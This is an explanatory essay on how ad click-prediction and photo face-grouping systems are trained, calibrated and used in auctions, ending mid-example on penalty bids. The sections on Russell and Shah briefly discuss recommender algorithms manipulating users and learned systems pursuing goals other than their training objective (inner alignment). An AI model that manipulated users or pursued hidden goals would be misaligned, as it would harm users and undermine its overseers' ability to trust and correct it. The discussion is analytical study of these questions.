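# Narrow objectives in deployed learning systems: ad click prediction and photo tagging

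## What an objective function is, and what it can leave out

An objective function is a formula that scores a machine-learning system during training. Training adjusts the system to improve its score, and anything the formula omits does not count toward the score. One widely used type of system predicts which advertisements people will click, and another sorts photographs by who or what appears in them. In both, the formula scores something easy to record, such as a click or a matching face, in place of something much harder to measure, such as whether the advertisement was useful to the person who saw it.

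### The two systems

An advertising system runs when somebody types a search or opens a feed. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt et al., 2013) describes this process in Google's search advertising. The system selects candidate ads by matching the search to keywords that advertisers have chosen. A model then uses the search query, the text of each ad and some data about the ad to produce one number per ad, the probability of a click if the ad appears. An auction combines these probabilities with the advertisers' bids to determine which ads appear, in what order, and what an advertiser pays for a click. The system makes many billions of predictions a day, so nobody reviews them individually. The models have grown a great deal since 2013. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) describes the large model behind ad recommendations on Instagram and Facebook, which trains on several thousand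 of the latest processors. For another model, launched on Instagram in late 2025, Meta (2026) reports a 3% rise in conversions (actions the advertiser wants, such as a purchase) and a 5% rise in click-through rate (the share of ad showings that lead to a click) among targeted users.

The photo system works on a private library. Google's *Set up & manage your face groups*, a help page for Google Photos, describes three steps. The software first detects whether a photo contains a face. It then builds a "face model", a set of numbers that represents the face, and uses it to estimate whether two images show the same person. Finally, it groups photos with very similar faces. The account holder can name a group, merge two groups that belong together, or remove a misplaced photo. Android Authority (2025) reported that Google built these groups more directly into the app's search in December 2025.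 Photo services also label objects and scenes ("dog", "beach") with a classifier, a model that distributes probability over a list of possible labels.

### Model, training, label, loss

A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Google's click model had billions of them in 2013, though it used only a few hundred inputs for a typical ad showing. Training goes through past examples, compares the model's output with what happened, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The record of what happened is called the label. For clicks, the label $y$ is 1 if the person clicked and 0 if not.

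Write $x$ for the list of inputs and $w$ for the weights. McMahan and colleagues used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

The objective function (or loss, when lower is better) was the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

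$$\ell = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

If the model predicts 2% and the person clicks, the loss is $-\log 0.02 \approx 3.91$. If the person doesn't click, it is $-\log 0.98 \approx 0.02$. The training procedure uses the slope of the loss, $(p-y)x$, to determine which way to move the weights. The slope depends only on the current weights, the inputs $x$ and the label $y$, so nothing else about the showing can affect how the model's weights change.

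A click is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they want. The server logs clicks, but advertisers want customers and users want to find things.

### Objective, decision rule and company aim

A click model is trained to predict clicks accurately, so the common description of ad systems, "the algorithm maximises clicks", misstates the training objective. The model can score very well on an ad that almost nobody clicks, as long as it predicts almost no clicks. A perfect forecast has an average log loss, where lower is better, of 0.098 for an ad with a 2% click rate and 0.168 for one with a 4% click rate, so the loss by itself gives no reason to prefer the ad that more people click.

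The pull towards clicks comes from the decision rule, the procedure that turns predictions into actions. At Google, that rule was the auction. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, Meta's auction combines the advertiser's bid strategy, the bid amount and the probability of the advertiser's chosen result into an "effective bid". A company can change rules like these without retraining its models. For example, it could stop showing payday-loan ads without changing any weight in the click model. Meta's *Explaining ranking* describes the AI systems in Meta's products as many models plus "dynamic rules", which helps explain why one can't infer a platform's conduct from a loss function.

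The company's aim is distinct from both the training objective and the decision rule. In slides for their 2013 talk, McMahan and colleagues pointed out that the search engine gets paid only if the user clicks, so search advertising revenue is closely tied to the quantity the model predicts. In photo software, the company's aim is further from what the model is trained to do. A face model is trained to tell faces apart, and the decision rule includes a match threshold, the similarity above which the system treats two faces as one person. Google's stated purpose is to help people search and manage their photos.

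Facebook's News Feed gives a documented case of a company changing its aim and then working downwards. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* reconstructs the change that Facebook announced in early 2018. Mark Zuckerberg told product teams to pursue "meaningful social interactions", apparently as a proxy for users' well-being. Facebook asked a panel of thousands of people which content they had found meaningful, built a model to predict such interactions, and put the predictions into the ranking formula. A related change to video cut time on Facebook by roughly 5% in one quarter, by the company's own estimate, so something real had shifted. Whether anybody's well-being improved is unknown, because Facebook published no evaluation. (The essay calls the ranking formula the "objective function", as plenty of engineers do. The term causes less trouble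 if it covers only the number that training pushes up or down, with the ranking formula counted as a decision rule.)

### Four kinds of omission

This section sorts omissions by where they occur: in the inputs, the label, the loss, or the way the model represents the system's own influence. This is a working division for these two systems and is not established in the literature.

A system's inputs may lack a relevant fact. Suppose someone searches for washing machines all week and then buys one in a shop. The ad system has a record of the searches but not the purchase, so it keeps predicting clicks that don't happen. In a photo library, the face itself may be missing because the person has turned away from the camera. Google addresses this by adding inputs. When Face Groups is on, the service may also use a person's clothing and how close together in time the photos were taken.

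The label may also leave out an outcome. A click counts as 1 whether it leads the user to what she was looking for or was an accident. In photo tagging, a match can be correct and still unwelcome, because "same person" doesn't record whether the user wants to see that person today. Google lets users block a face from the "memories" its photo app shows them. This setting is part of the decision rule and doesn't change the face-matching objective.

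The loss may also fail to reflect that some errors do more harm than others. Suppose a model predicts a 10% chance of a click on a gambling ad, shown to someone who is trying to quit, and a 10% chance of a click on an ad for socks. Neither gets a click. Each error adds $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.105$ to the loss, though the gambling ad may have done harm and the sock ad almost certainly did none. The same problem arises in a photo classifier trained with log loss. If it gives the correct label "person" a probability of 5%, the loss is about 3.0, whether the other 95% went to "statue" or to a label that would insult the person in the picture.

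An objective function can also leave out the effects of the system's own choices. Showing a person the same ad ten times in a week may teach her to ignore ads, but each showing enters the training data as a separate row with its own 0 or 1. Google Photos sometimes suggests that two face groups belong together, and the user answers "Same", "Different" or "Not sure". A service that trained on such answers would get labels only for pairs that its current model scored as similar enough to suggest. If a person's photos never prompted a suggestion, the service would get no corrections for them, and the model's errors on those photos could persist indefinitely.

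These categories overlap. The user's weariness with ads could also count as a missing outcome, since a label that covered a month instead of a moment could capture it. The division is useful mainly because the repairs differ: another input, another label, unequal weights on errors, or an experiment that varies what the system does and measures the results.

### Why richer inputs repair only missing facts

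It's natural to hope that a model with enough information about people would sort all of this out. A short calculation shows why the hope fails. Take all the showings that share the same inputs $x$, and suppose that a fraction $q$ of them lead to a click. If the model predicts $p$ for all of them, its average log loss is

$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p = q$. For any given set of inputs, the best possible model therefore outputs the share of showings with those inputs that were clicked. Adding inputs splits the showings into finer groups, each with its own $q$, but every $q$ is still the share of showings that were clicked.

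Suppose two ads have the same bid. One has an honest headline, and 2% of viewers click it. The other has a misleading headline, and 4% click it, but most of them leave annoyed. A model that can't tell the ads apart predicts 3% for both, so an auction that multiplies bid by predicted click rate has to break a tie. If the model gets a new input that flags misleading headlines, its predictions become 2% and 4%, and its average log loss falls from 0.1347 to 0.1330, which counts as an improvement in training. The misleading ad now wins every time. Users get a worse result even though the model has more relevant information, because $y$ doesn't include their annoyance.

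Better inputs can partly make up for what an objective leaves out. They make errors rarer, but nobody predicts clicks with anything near certainty, so some harmful errors will remain. If a click model's inputs included the number of earlier showings, it could predict that an ad's tenth showing is unlikely to get a click. It still wouldn't account for how the tenth showing makes a click on the eleventh less likely, because the loss scores each showing separately.

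An objective can be called context-blind if it gives no weight to facts, outcomes or harms that people would consider relevant. The term describes the objective, regardless of how much context the inputs contain.

### Russell's standard model

Alignment theory studies how to get AI systems to do what people want. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the general form of this set-up the "standard model", in which machines optimise a fixed objective that humans supply. He finds the same pattern well beyond AI. Control engineers minimise a cost function, economists design policies to maximise welfare or profit, and statisticians minimise an expected loss, as in click prediction. Russell traces the worry about choosing the wrong objective to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine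 is the purpose which we really desire".

The argument depends on whether anyone can write down a system's purpose in full. The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, the textbook Russell wrote with Peter Norvig, contrasts chess, which has a built-in objective, with driving. A driverless car needs to arrive safely, but it can be perfectly safe only by staying in the garage, and there is no obvious formula for how much risk it should accept to make progress or how much it may annoy other drivers. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell concludes that there is very little chance of specifying objectives completely and correctly outside artificial settings. He proposes instead building machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence of it. He also argues that click optimisation changes users and, elsewhere, that photo labelling suffered from a loss function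 that weighted all errors equally, although some were worse than others.

The diagnosis applies less well to click prediction as pure forecasting, which is more like chess than driving because "will this showing get a click?" is a complete question and log loss is a sound way to score the answers. The objective becomes incomplete when a company uses those answers to choose what people see. Calling the objective "fixed" also needs qualification. Partnership on AI argues that the problem is much easier for today's narrow systems than for a future general intelligence, because their operators can watch what happens and change the objective. That seems right, and the News Feed change is an example. But operators can correct only what they notice and care to correct. A new metric also leaves things out, and it tends to become a worse measure once people make it a target, an effect known as Goodhart's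 law.

### In what sense a predictor has a goal

Russell writes that machines have no objectives of their own and that we give them some. This is more careful than the common statement that a click model "wants" clicks, or his own statement elsewhere that a content-selection algorithm "learns how to modify" its user's mind to maximise its reward. The training procedure supports the more careful description. Training picked a setting of the weights with low loss. We learn little from this about what the model wants, just as a breeder who selects greyhounds for speed learns little about what the dogs want.

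Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who reviewed *Human Compatible* in his newsletter, objected that the book makes safety sound like a matter of choosing the right objective. He pointed to a further problem called inner alignment, which is whether a trained system actually pursues the objective its designers trained it on. The objection concerns learned agents, which choose actions in pursuit of something, so it has little application to a click model of the 2013 type. That model multiplies inputs by weights, adds them up and returns a probability. It doesn't compare possible futures and has no means of preferring one with more clicks. A much larger network could in principle contain something closer to planning, but low loss on click data wouldn't show that it did. Researchers would need evidence about how the network computes its predictions, or about what it does when predicting clicks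 accurately and influencing them require different outputs.

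## How clicks are predicted and how the prediction chooses an ad

### One showing, from search to weight update

Suppose a shoe shop has chosen "running shoes" as a keyword. When someone types that phrase into a search engine, the shop's ad becomes a candidate. Software converts the situation into inputs, mostly yes-or-no facts such as whether the query contains "running", whether the ad contains "sale", and whether the search comes from Canada. The logistic model of McMahan and colleagues has one weight for each possible fact and uses them to compute a click probability, say 2%. If the ad wins a place on the page, the server logs whether the person clicks it.

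Then the weights change. Each takes a small step against the slope of the loss, $(p-y)x$:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,(p-y)\,x$$

The learning rate, $\eta$, sets the size of the step. For a fact that holds, $x=1$, so when the prediction is 2%, a click raises the fact's weight by $0.98\eta$ and a non-click lowers it by $0.02\eta$. One click therefore changes the weight 49 times as much as one non-click, and the changes cancel when there is one click for every 49 non-clicks, a click rate of 2%. For a showing with 100 facts and a learning rate of 0.001, a click raises the prediction for an identical showing from 2.00% to 2.20%, and a non-click lowers it to 1.996%.

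Google's version gave every weight its own learning rate, which shrank as evidence about the corresponding fact accumulated. Over time, the weight for a common word therefore changes much less with each new example than the weight for a rare word. This change reduced a measure of ranking error by 11.2%, when the engineers considered even a 1% reduction large. In some of Google's models, half of all the distinct facts were so rare that they appeared only once in billions of examples.

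If a fraudulent shoe shop ran an ad that produced the same inputs as the honest shop's ad, a click would change every weight by exactly the same amount, because $p$, $y$ and $x$ would all be the same. The update has no term for whether the shoes arrive. A platform can act on suspected fraud without changing the update, for instance by making suspect advertisers bid more to win.

A logged 0 is also ambiguous, because the person may have rejected the ad or may never have scrolled down to it. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version of Google's search-ad model that deals with this in two ways. It takes the ad's position and format as inputs, and its training data leaves out all but a sample of the showings that the person very probably never saw.

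In 2013, Google also trained on every search where somebody clicked an ad but only a fraction of the rest, because there were so many non-clicks. If it kept one in ten of the rest, each of those counted ten times in the loss, so the predictions stayed unbiased. Google used this multiplier to correct for sampling, but it could also make an error on a gambling ad count for more than an error on a sock ad, if somebody decided how much more.

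### The same task at today's scale

By 2022 Google had replaced the single weighted sum with a neural network, which passes its inputs through several layers of weights. Anil and colleagues report that the model had billions of weights, trained on more than a hundred billion examples and handled well over a hundred thousand requests a second. Google still trained it on the log loss of the observed click, with some further loss terms that improved the model. Anil and colleagues write that clicks matter so much because companies often use them as the primary signal of how useful ads are to users.

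Meta's current systems are even larger. A 2025 engineering post by Meta introduced GEM, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, which trains on ad content and on people's behaviour towards ads and ordinary posts. Its inputs include a person's activity history, age and location, along with the ad's format and a numerical description of its text and images. Engineers train hundreds of smaller models partly to reproduce GEM's predictions, and these smaller models serve the users. GEM's predictions go out of date, so a small added component adjusts them to the latest recorded outcomes. Each part of the product has its own target, such as clicks or conversions.

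In August 2026 Meta said that GEM has trillions of parameters in lookup tables, which hold a list of numbers for each item the model recognises, plus billions in the layers that combine them. Meta described its tasks as predicting click and conversion rates. According to another Meta post from that month, the system first uses an offline model to condense thousands of a person's past clicks, views and purchases into a compact summary, without reference to any particular ad. When the person opens the app, a faster model combines the summary with fresh signals and the candidate ads. The Adaptive Ranking Model, the system behind the Instagram gains mentioned earlier, runs when an ad is requested. According to Meta, it has on the order of a trillion parameters and answers in roughly a tenth of a second, partly because it processes the user's data once per request instead of once per ad.

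The posts report these gains:

| System | Conversions | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| GEM, second quarter of 2025 | +5% on Instagram, +3% on Facebook Feed | none given |
| Adaptive Ranking Model, since late 2025 | +3% on Instagram, targeted users | +5% click-through rate, same users |
| Long-history models with other modelling changes, cumulative to August 2026 | +6% on Instagram, +3% on Facebook | +3.5% on Facebook |

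The company reported all of these figures itself, without giving error ranges or describing the tests behind them. The rows overlap, so their figures can't be added together. They also don't separate purchases that the ads caused from purchases that would have happened anyway. Still, a company of this size can run very large experiments, and I see no particular reason to doubt that the models predict better than the ones they replaced.

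The measure of model quality has changed less than the hardware. Meta's engineers use normalised entropy, which is the model's log loss divided by the loss of a model that predicts the average rate for everybody. They find that it improves by about the same amount each time they multiply the computing power by a given factor. A conversion, such as a purchase, is a stricter label than a click, because an accidental tap can count as a click but not as a purchase. But purchases usually happen on another company's website, and the platform may have no record of them. Meta estimated that it was missing about 8% of web conversions on Apple's mobile devices, down from 15%, according to Kennedy's *How to Structure for Scale on Facebook*, an article produced in collaboration with Meta.

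### The auction score

A prediction affects what people see only when the auction combines it with a bid. If an advertiser will pay $b$ for a click and the model predicts a click with probability $p$, each showing is worth $b \times p$ to that advertiser. An ad with a $2.00 bid and a predicted rate of 1% is worth 2.0 cents per showing. An ad with a $0.50 bid and a predicted rate of 5% is worth 2.5 cents, so it wins even though its bid is a quarter as large.

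Suppose the 5% was a mistake and the true rate is 3%. Then the cheaper ad is worth 1.5 cents and should have lost. An error of two percentage points, which would look trivial in most uses of machine learning, has changed which ad the person sees. The two ads are worth the same, 2.0 cents, when the cheaper ad's rate is 4%.

Meta adds a further ingredient. Instagram's help page on ads and machine learning describes a "total value score" that takes in the advertiser's bid, the estimated action rate and the quality of the ad, and says the ad with the highest total gets the place. Quality comes from more models. They draw on feedback such as people hiding the ad, and on signs like sensational language or too much text in the image. The page doesn't say how the three ingredients combine. Graphed's *What is Facebook Ad Bidding?*, an explainer from a marketing-software vendor, offers a formula that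 "looks something like this":

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality}$$

Other vendors multiply by quality instead, and the difference could matter a good deal. In the example above, an added penalty of slightly more than half a cent would keep the $0.50 ad from being shown. The same penalty would barely affect a law firm that bids $50 at a 1% click rate, since each showing of its ad is worth 50 cents. A multiplier of 0.7 would cut the value of both ads by 30%. Outsiders who don't know the form of the quality term or the size of its weights can't work out how many complaints it takes to keep a lucrative ad off the screen.

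Advertisers can choose the action whose probability enters the calculation, according to Meta's developer documentation, updated in June 2026. In Meta's example, an app maker can pay for reach and have a given number of people see the ad, or choose installs and have the system look for people likely to install the app. Other goals include link clicks, purchases and "post engagement", which covers likes, comments, shares and photo tags. If an advertiser chooses a common, inexpensive action, the ad goes to people likely to take that action.

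### Calibration

The auction example shows why the size of a prediction matters as well as its rank. Predictions are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 2% of the showings with a prediction of 2% lead to a click. A model can be calibrated and still be no help in choosing between ads, for example if 2% of all showings lead to clicks and the model predicts 2% every time.

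Predicted click rates also need to be accurate in size, not just in the right order. Doubling every prediction would leave the order unchanged in an auction that ranked ads only by bid times predicted click rate. But it would give clicks more weight relative to any quality term added to the score, and it would favour advertisers who bid per click over those who bid per showing. It would also make showing an ad seem more worthwhile compared with leaving the space empty. Ad systems often leave the space empty, as Anil and colleagues point out, so they need an estimate of what each ad is worth by itself.

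In one example, two shops' ads compete on a search for "yarn for sale". The first ad has an estimated click rate of 15.3% and the second 10.4%, so the second shop has to bid about 47% more per click to win. Training on log loss generally gets the average prediction right across a whole data set, but it can still leave one shop's rate too high and the other's too low. These errors matter because the auction depends on how the two rates compare.

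Google's 2013 system handled part of the problem after training, with a correction function that turned the model's output into a better-calibrated number. The simplest version was

$$\tau(p) = \gamma\,p^{\kappa}$$

where engineers fitted $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ to past data. If $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, for instance, every prediction shrinks by a tenth. A more flexible rising curve did better at the high and low ends of the range. McMahan and colleagues wanted predictions to hold up on many different slices of the data, such as countries and query topics, because a small overall improvement can hide gains in one country and losses in another. The trouble is that a model can be right on average for Canada and right on average for loan ads, and still be wrong about loan ads in Canada. Somebody has to think of the slice and check it.

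### Why the winning ad is often an overestimate

Suppose ten ads have equal bids and the same true click rate, 3%, and the model's estimate for each is independently either 2% or 4%, with equal chance. The estimates are right on average, but the chance that at least one of the ten is 4% is 99.9%, so the winner almost always has a prediction of 4% and a true rate of 3%. With only two ads, the winner's average prediction is 3.5%. Choosing the highest estimate favours ads whose click rates the model has overestimated, and the winner's average overestimate grows with the number of candidates.

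New ads are the most exposed, because the model has seen so little of them. An ad system can't simply avoid them, as it has to show an ad to learn how people respond. Google's engineers therefore computed a cheap uncertainty score alongside each prediction, which could help them balance trying out new ads against showing proven ones. (An ad that never wins gets no clicks and no non-clicks, so an underestimate can go uncorrected for a long time.)

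Calibration can remove the error in this simple example. Ads with a predicted click rate of 4% are clicked 3% of the time, so a correction function fitted to all ten ads would lower those predictions. More generally, if scores are calibrated and the system selects ads only by score, the selected ads are calibrated too. Real systems also select on bids, filters and business rules, so the selected ads may differ from rejected ads with the same scores.

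In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measured this in Microsoft's search advertising. Their score estimated whether an ad was relevant to a query, and they checked it against judgements made under a fixed rubric, so the results don't directly measure errors in click prediction. But these judgements gave them labels even for ads that nobody saw, and let them compare scores with outcomes at each stage.

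Their central formula gives the error among the survivors of a filter. Let $e$ be the outcome (1 for relevant, 0 for not) minus the score, and let $s$ be 1 if the ad survives and 0 if not. Among ads in the same narrow band of scores,

$$\text{average } e \text{ after the filter} = \text{average } e \text{ before it} + \frac{\text{covariance of } e \text{ and } s}{\text{share of ads that survive}}$$

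If 100 ads each have a score of 60% and 60 of them are relevant, the score is calibrated and the first term on the right is zero. If a filter then keeps 30 relevant ads and 30 irrelevant ones, the covariance is $-0.06$ and the survival probability is 0.6, which gives an error of $-0.10$. The remaining ads still have a score of 60%, but only half of them are relevant. The model did not change, but the filter used other information that was correlated with irrelevance.

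At Microsoft, when the model produced its scores, the average gap between scores and outcomes was 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points in the two regions studied. After filtering, just before the auction, the gap was 7.8 and 8.1 points. Almost all of the increase came from selection among ads with similar scores. Improving the model's original calibration would not have fixed this, because that calibration was already fine.

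Somani and colleagues fitted a new correction to about 500,000 labelled ads that had survived the filters, and applied it just before the auction. The gap fell to 3.1 and 2.3 points. They have to keep refitting the correction, because each version changes which ads get through and therefore the population that the next version must fit. Earlier work that they cite, by McMahan and Omkar Muralidharan, showed that recalibrating on the winners of an auction can cycle without settling for this reason. The 2013 Google paper also notes that the feedback loop rules out theoretical guarantees about calibration without strong extra assumptions.

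### A loss that reflects the auction

If some prediction errors change the winner and others don't, perhaps the loss should reflect that. Hummel and McAfee (2017), in *Loss Functions for Predicted Click-Through Rates in Auctions for Online Advertising*, worked out what such a loss would look like. Let $p$ be the predicted click rate, $q$ the true one, $b$ the bid and $A$ the value per showing of the best rival ad, which varies from auction to auction with density $g$. The value lost through the error is

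$$\int_{bq}^{bp} (A - bq)\,g(A)\,dA$$

The formula covers only the auctions in which the prediction error changes which ad wins. If the prediction is too high, the ad wrongly beats rivals worth between $bq$ and $bp$, and each such win wastes the difference between the rival's value and the ad's value, $bq$. If the prediction is too low, the ad wrongly loses to rivals in that range.

The earlier auction illustrates the contrast with log loss if the rival is fixed at 2.0 cents a showing and the $0.50 ad has a true click rate of 3%. The last column shows how far the average log loss exceeds the minimum, which a correct prediction would achieve.

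| Predicted rate | Value in the auction | Winner | Value lost per showing | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5 cents | rival | 0 | 0 |
| 3.9% | 1.95 cents | rival | 0 | 0.0012 |
| 5% | 2.5 cents | $0.50 ad | 0.5 cents | 0.0049 |
| 10% | 5.0 cents | $0.50 ad | 0.5 cents | 0.0365 |

Raising the prediction from 3.9% to 5% adds little log loss but makes the wrong ad win. Raising it further to 10% multiplies the extra log loss by more than seven but doesn't change the auction's result. With many possible rivals, the harm rises gradually instead of all at once. Small errors still matter a lot when the prediction is close to the point where the winner changes, and increasing an error that is already very large does little further harm.

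Both losses are lowest when the prediction is correct, so the new loss has an advantage only when the model can't be right everywhere and the choice of loss affects where the errors fall. Hummel and McAfee think this is nearly always the case, since nobody can correctly specify a model with billions of inputs. The new loss isn't convex, which means step-by-step training can get stuck short of the best answer, so they construct a convex approximation. The loss also depends on the bid, which might let an advertiser shift its own predicted click rate by changing its bid. To prevent this, they give a version that averages over bids. Their simulations suggest that the gain in efficiency is "likely to be small".

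That modest result suggests that log loss does little harm when used to run the auction, but it doesn't show that the auction measures the right things. In the paper's formula, the value of showing an ad is the bid times the click rate, so a fraudulent ad with an accurate prediction has a loss of zero. The new loss brings training closer to what the auction rewards, but the auction doesn't count users' interests separately.

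### When better predictions lead to better results

In *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions*, Badanidiyuru (2026) tested mathematically whether sharper predictions must help the platform and its advertisers. The analysis sets prediction error aside by making every model perfectly calibrated, and a better model is one that divides users into finer groups. Software bids for the advertisers, either to get as many sales as possible at a target average cost, or to maximise the value of sales minus what the advertiser pays for them.

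Better predictions can lower a platform's revenue by reducing competition between advertisers. Suppose a shoe shop and a cookware shop each value a sale at $1, and the auction charges the winner the second-highest bid. A crude model that doesn't distinguish runners from cooks predicts a 2% chance of a sale for either ad, so both shops bid 2 cents and the platform collects 2 cents a showing. A finer model correctly predicts that runners buy the shoes 3.5% of the time and the pans 0.5% of the time, with the figures reversed for cooks. The shop whose product suits the viewer now wins with a bid of 3.5 cents and pays the other shop's bid of 0.5 cents. The expected value of sales rises from 2 cents to 3.5 cents a showing, but the platform's revenue falls by three quarters.

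Of the combinations of auction, bidder and budget that Badanidiyuru studied, only three guarantee that better predictions won't make the outcome worse. If the winner pays its own bid and the bidders have cost targets but no budget limits, better predictions can't reduce revenue. If the winner pays the second-highest bid and the bidders maximise net value without budget limits, better predictions can't reduce the total value of sales. The third guarantee applies to a central planner who knows the bidders' values and assigns showings directly. This is a theoretical benchmark, because no one could run it as an auction with strategic bidders. In the other combinations, including the ordinary ones with budgets, there are counterexamples in which better predictions make the outcome worse.

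The counterexample does not show how often a better prediction model leads to worse results. Meta's reported gains suggest that better models usually improve results in practice, and Badanidiyuru recommends that platforms check each improvement with a simulation or a live experiment, which large platforms do anyway. But the result undercuts the habit of treating lower log loss as progress in itself. "Better" here also means better for the platform and the advertisers, since the analysis does not include users who would rather have seen neither ad.

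### The case for the design

The strongest argument for multiplying bids by click rates is that ranking ads by bid alone could let the richest advertiser put the same ad in front of everyone. When advertisers pay per click, an ad that nobody clicks earns the platform nothing, however high the bid. Multiplying by click rate lets a small shop with a relevant ad beat a large one with an irrelevant ad, as the $0.50 bidder did. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* claims that advertisers, publishers and users all benefit when an auction ranks ads by bids, campaign goals and quality. It also describes an option to pay only for conversions, which ties the platform's income more closely to what the advertiser wants.

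Because it is paid per click, the platform also has a reason to predict accurately. Suppose the winner pays the lowest price per click that would have kept it ahead. If the model wrongly predicts a 5% click rate for the $0.50 ad, that ad wins at 40 cents a click. At its true rate of 3%, it brings in 1.2 cents a showing. With a correct prediction, the $2.00 ad would have won at $1.50 a click and brought in 1.5 cents a showing.

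That argument is weaker where the platform charges per impression, meaning each time the ad is shown. One widely used type of Meta campaign requires this billing, while the system bids "high when the impression is likely to work for your goals", according to Meta's documentation. If the ads in the example were billed this way, the overestimated ad would still win, and its advertiser would owe 2.0 cents per showing whether or not anybody clicked. At a true rate of 3%, each click would cost the advertiser 67 cents, against a bid of 50 cents. The platform would collect 2.0 cents instead of the 1.5 cents a correct prediction would have brought in, so in that one auction it would profit from the error at the advertiser's expense.

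It probably can't profit like that for long. Advertisers watch their costs and can lower their bids or leave, and Meta says the actual cost per result is usually around or below the bid when the advertiser sets one. So there is still pressure towards accuracy, but it depends on advertisers measuring their results, and small ones may not do this well.

Users have less leverage than advertisers because they don't pay and have no bid to lower. Their interests affect the score mainly through the quality term, which counts ad hides, and these are direct evidence that a person didn't want an ad. Instagram says that clickbait doesn't improve an ad's performance, but without the weights or any published test, this is a claim about how the system is meant to work. Hiding also depends on the person noticing a problem, so someone who believes they found a bargain on shoes that don't exist has no reason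 to hide the ad.

The Microsoft experiment is the best evidence for the defence. It ran for 20 days on 5% of searches in the two regions. With corrected relevance scores, the existing quality threshold removed poor ads that had previously passed because their scores were inflated. The number of ads fell by 3.1% in one region and 9.2% in the other, while click-through rates rose by 1.0% and 2.0%. The share of people who came straight back after clicking, a common sign of disappointment, fell by 1.2% and 2.4%. Revenue per search page showed no statistically significant change. Showing people fewer bad ads therefore seems to have cost Microsoft little or nothing, which is consistent with the defence's premise that the interests of platform and user are close. But the correction depended on relevance labels from outside the click log.

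## What a click leaves out: fraud, wasted advertising and lost attention

As with the fraudulent shoe shop, a click on a scam ad gets the label 1 even if the viewer later loses her savings. The label also leaves out possible losses to advertisers and platforms. An advertiser may pay to reach someone who was about to buy anyway, and a platform that shows too many bad ads may lead people to stop looking at ads.

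### Scam ads on Meta's platforms

In November 2025, Horwitz (2025), a reporter at Reuters, described internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertising. According to this reporting, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's personalisation system tries to match ads to each user's interests.

This can happen without any error in the model. People who clicked one get-rich-quick ad may be more likely than others to click the next, and training rewards a model for predicting this correctly, as with the misleading headline.

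In December 2024 Meta staff estimated that the company's platforms showed users about 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from these ads, according to another internal document, or roughly an eighth of a cent per showing. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far that year.

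Meta had also projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Stone called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said Meta later found that the true figure was lower. He declined to give the new figure.

People often mix up the $7 billion and the $16 billion. The $16 billion also covers illegal casinos, sexual services and dubious health products. BLB&G's *People of the State of California v. Meta*, a law firm's summary of one of the lawsuits against the company, describes the $7 billion as more than 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue. Meta's revenue that year was $164.5 billion, so $7 billion is about 4%.

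None of these figures include victims' losses. In March 2025, US prosecutors said the FBI had seized $214 million from the promoters of a single stock fraud, which used Facebook and Instagram ads to draw people into WhatsApp groups run by fake investment advisers.

### What a 95% threshold implies

Meta used automated systems separate from the click model to detect fraud. Before each auction, these systems estimated the probability that the advertiser was a fraudster. According to Horwitz, Meta banned advertisers only when this probability was at least 95%. It charged advertisers more if they fell below that threshold but still seemed likely to be scammers.

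A threshold like this implies a judgement about the costs of different mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability of fraud, $F$ the cost of leaving a fraudulent advertiser in place, and $L$ the cost of banning an honest one. A ban has the lower expected cost when

$$pF > (1-p)L, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{L}{L+F}$$

A threshold of 95% minimises the expected loss only if $L = 19F$, meaning that banning one honest advertiser is as bad as leaving 19 fraudulent ones in place. Since Meta's alternative to a ban was to charge more, $F$ is the harm that remains after the price increase. If the fraud scores are calibrated, 90 of every 100 advertisers with a score of 90% are fraudsters, and under this rule Meta would keep all 100.

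Some caution about bans is reasonable, because a wrongful ban can cut off a small business from its customers and the scores may be less reliable than they look. But a single fraud can take someone's savings, so it is hard to see how nineteen to one could be right for society as a whole. The ratio makes more sense if $L$ and $F$ count only the costs to the platform, since the platform loses a banned advertiser's spending, while most of the loss from a fraud falls on the victim.

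Other rules depended openly on money. A small advertiser could collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million in the first half of 2025, including the cost of blocking honest ads by mistake. Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit, but the manager in charge had written to staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

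Meta also compared expected fines with revenue. In one internal document, it anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. Another document noted that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk, almost certainly more than any settlement would cost. According to the same document, Meta's leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

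### How penalty bids work

Meta applies its higher prices for suspected scammers, which it called "penalty bids", through the ad auction. Their effect depends on who sees the ad.

Suppose a suspected scammer bids $2.00 a click against one honest rival, whose ad is worth 1.5 cents a showing. Nine in ten viewers have a 1% chance of clicking the scam ad, and the tenth, who has clicked similar ads before, has a 4% chance. Suppose also the penalty halves the scam ad's score, and the winner pays the lowest price that would have kept it ahead.

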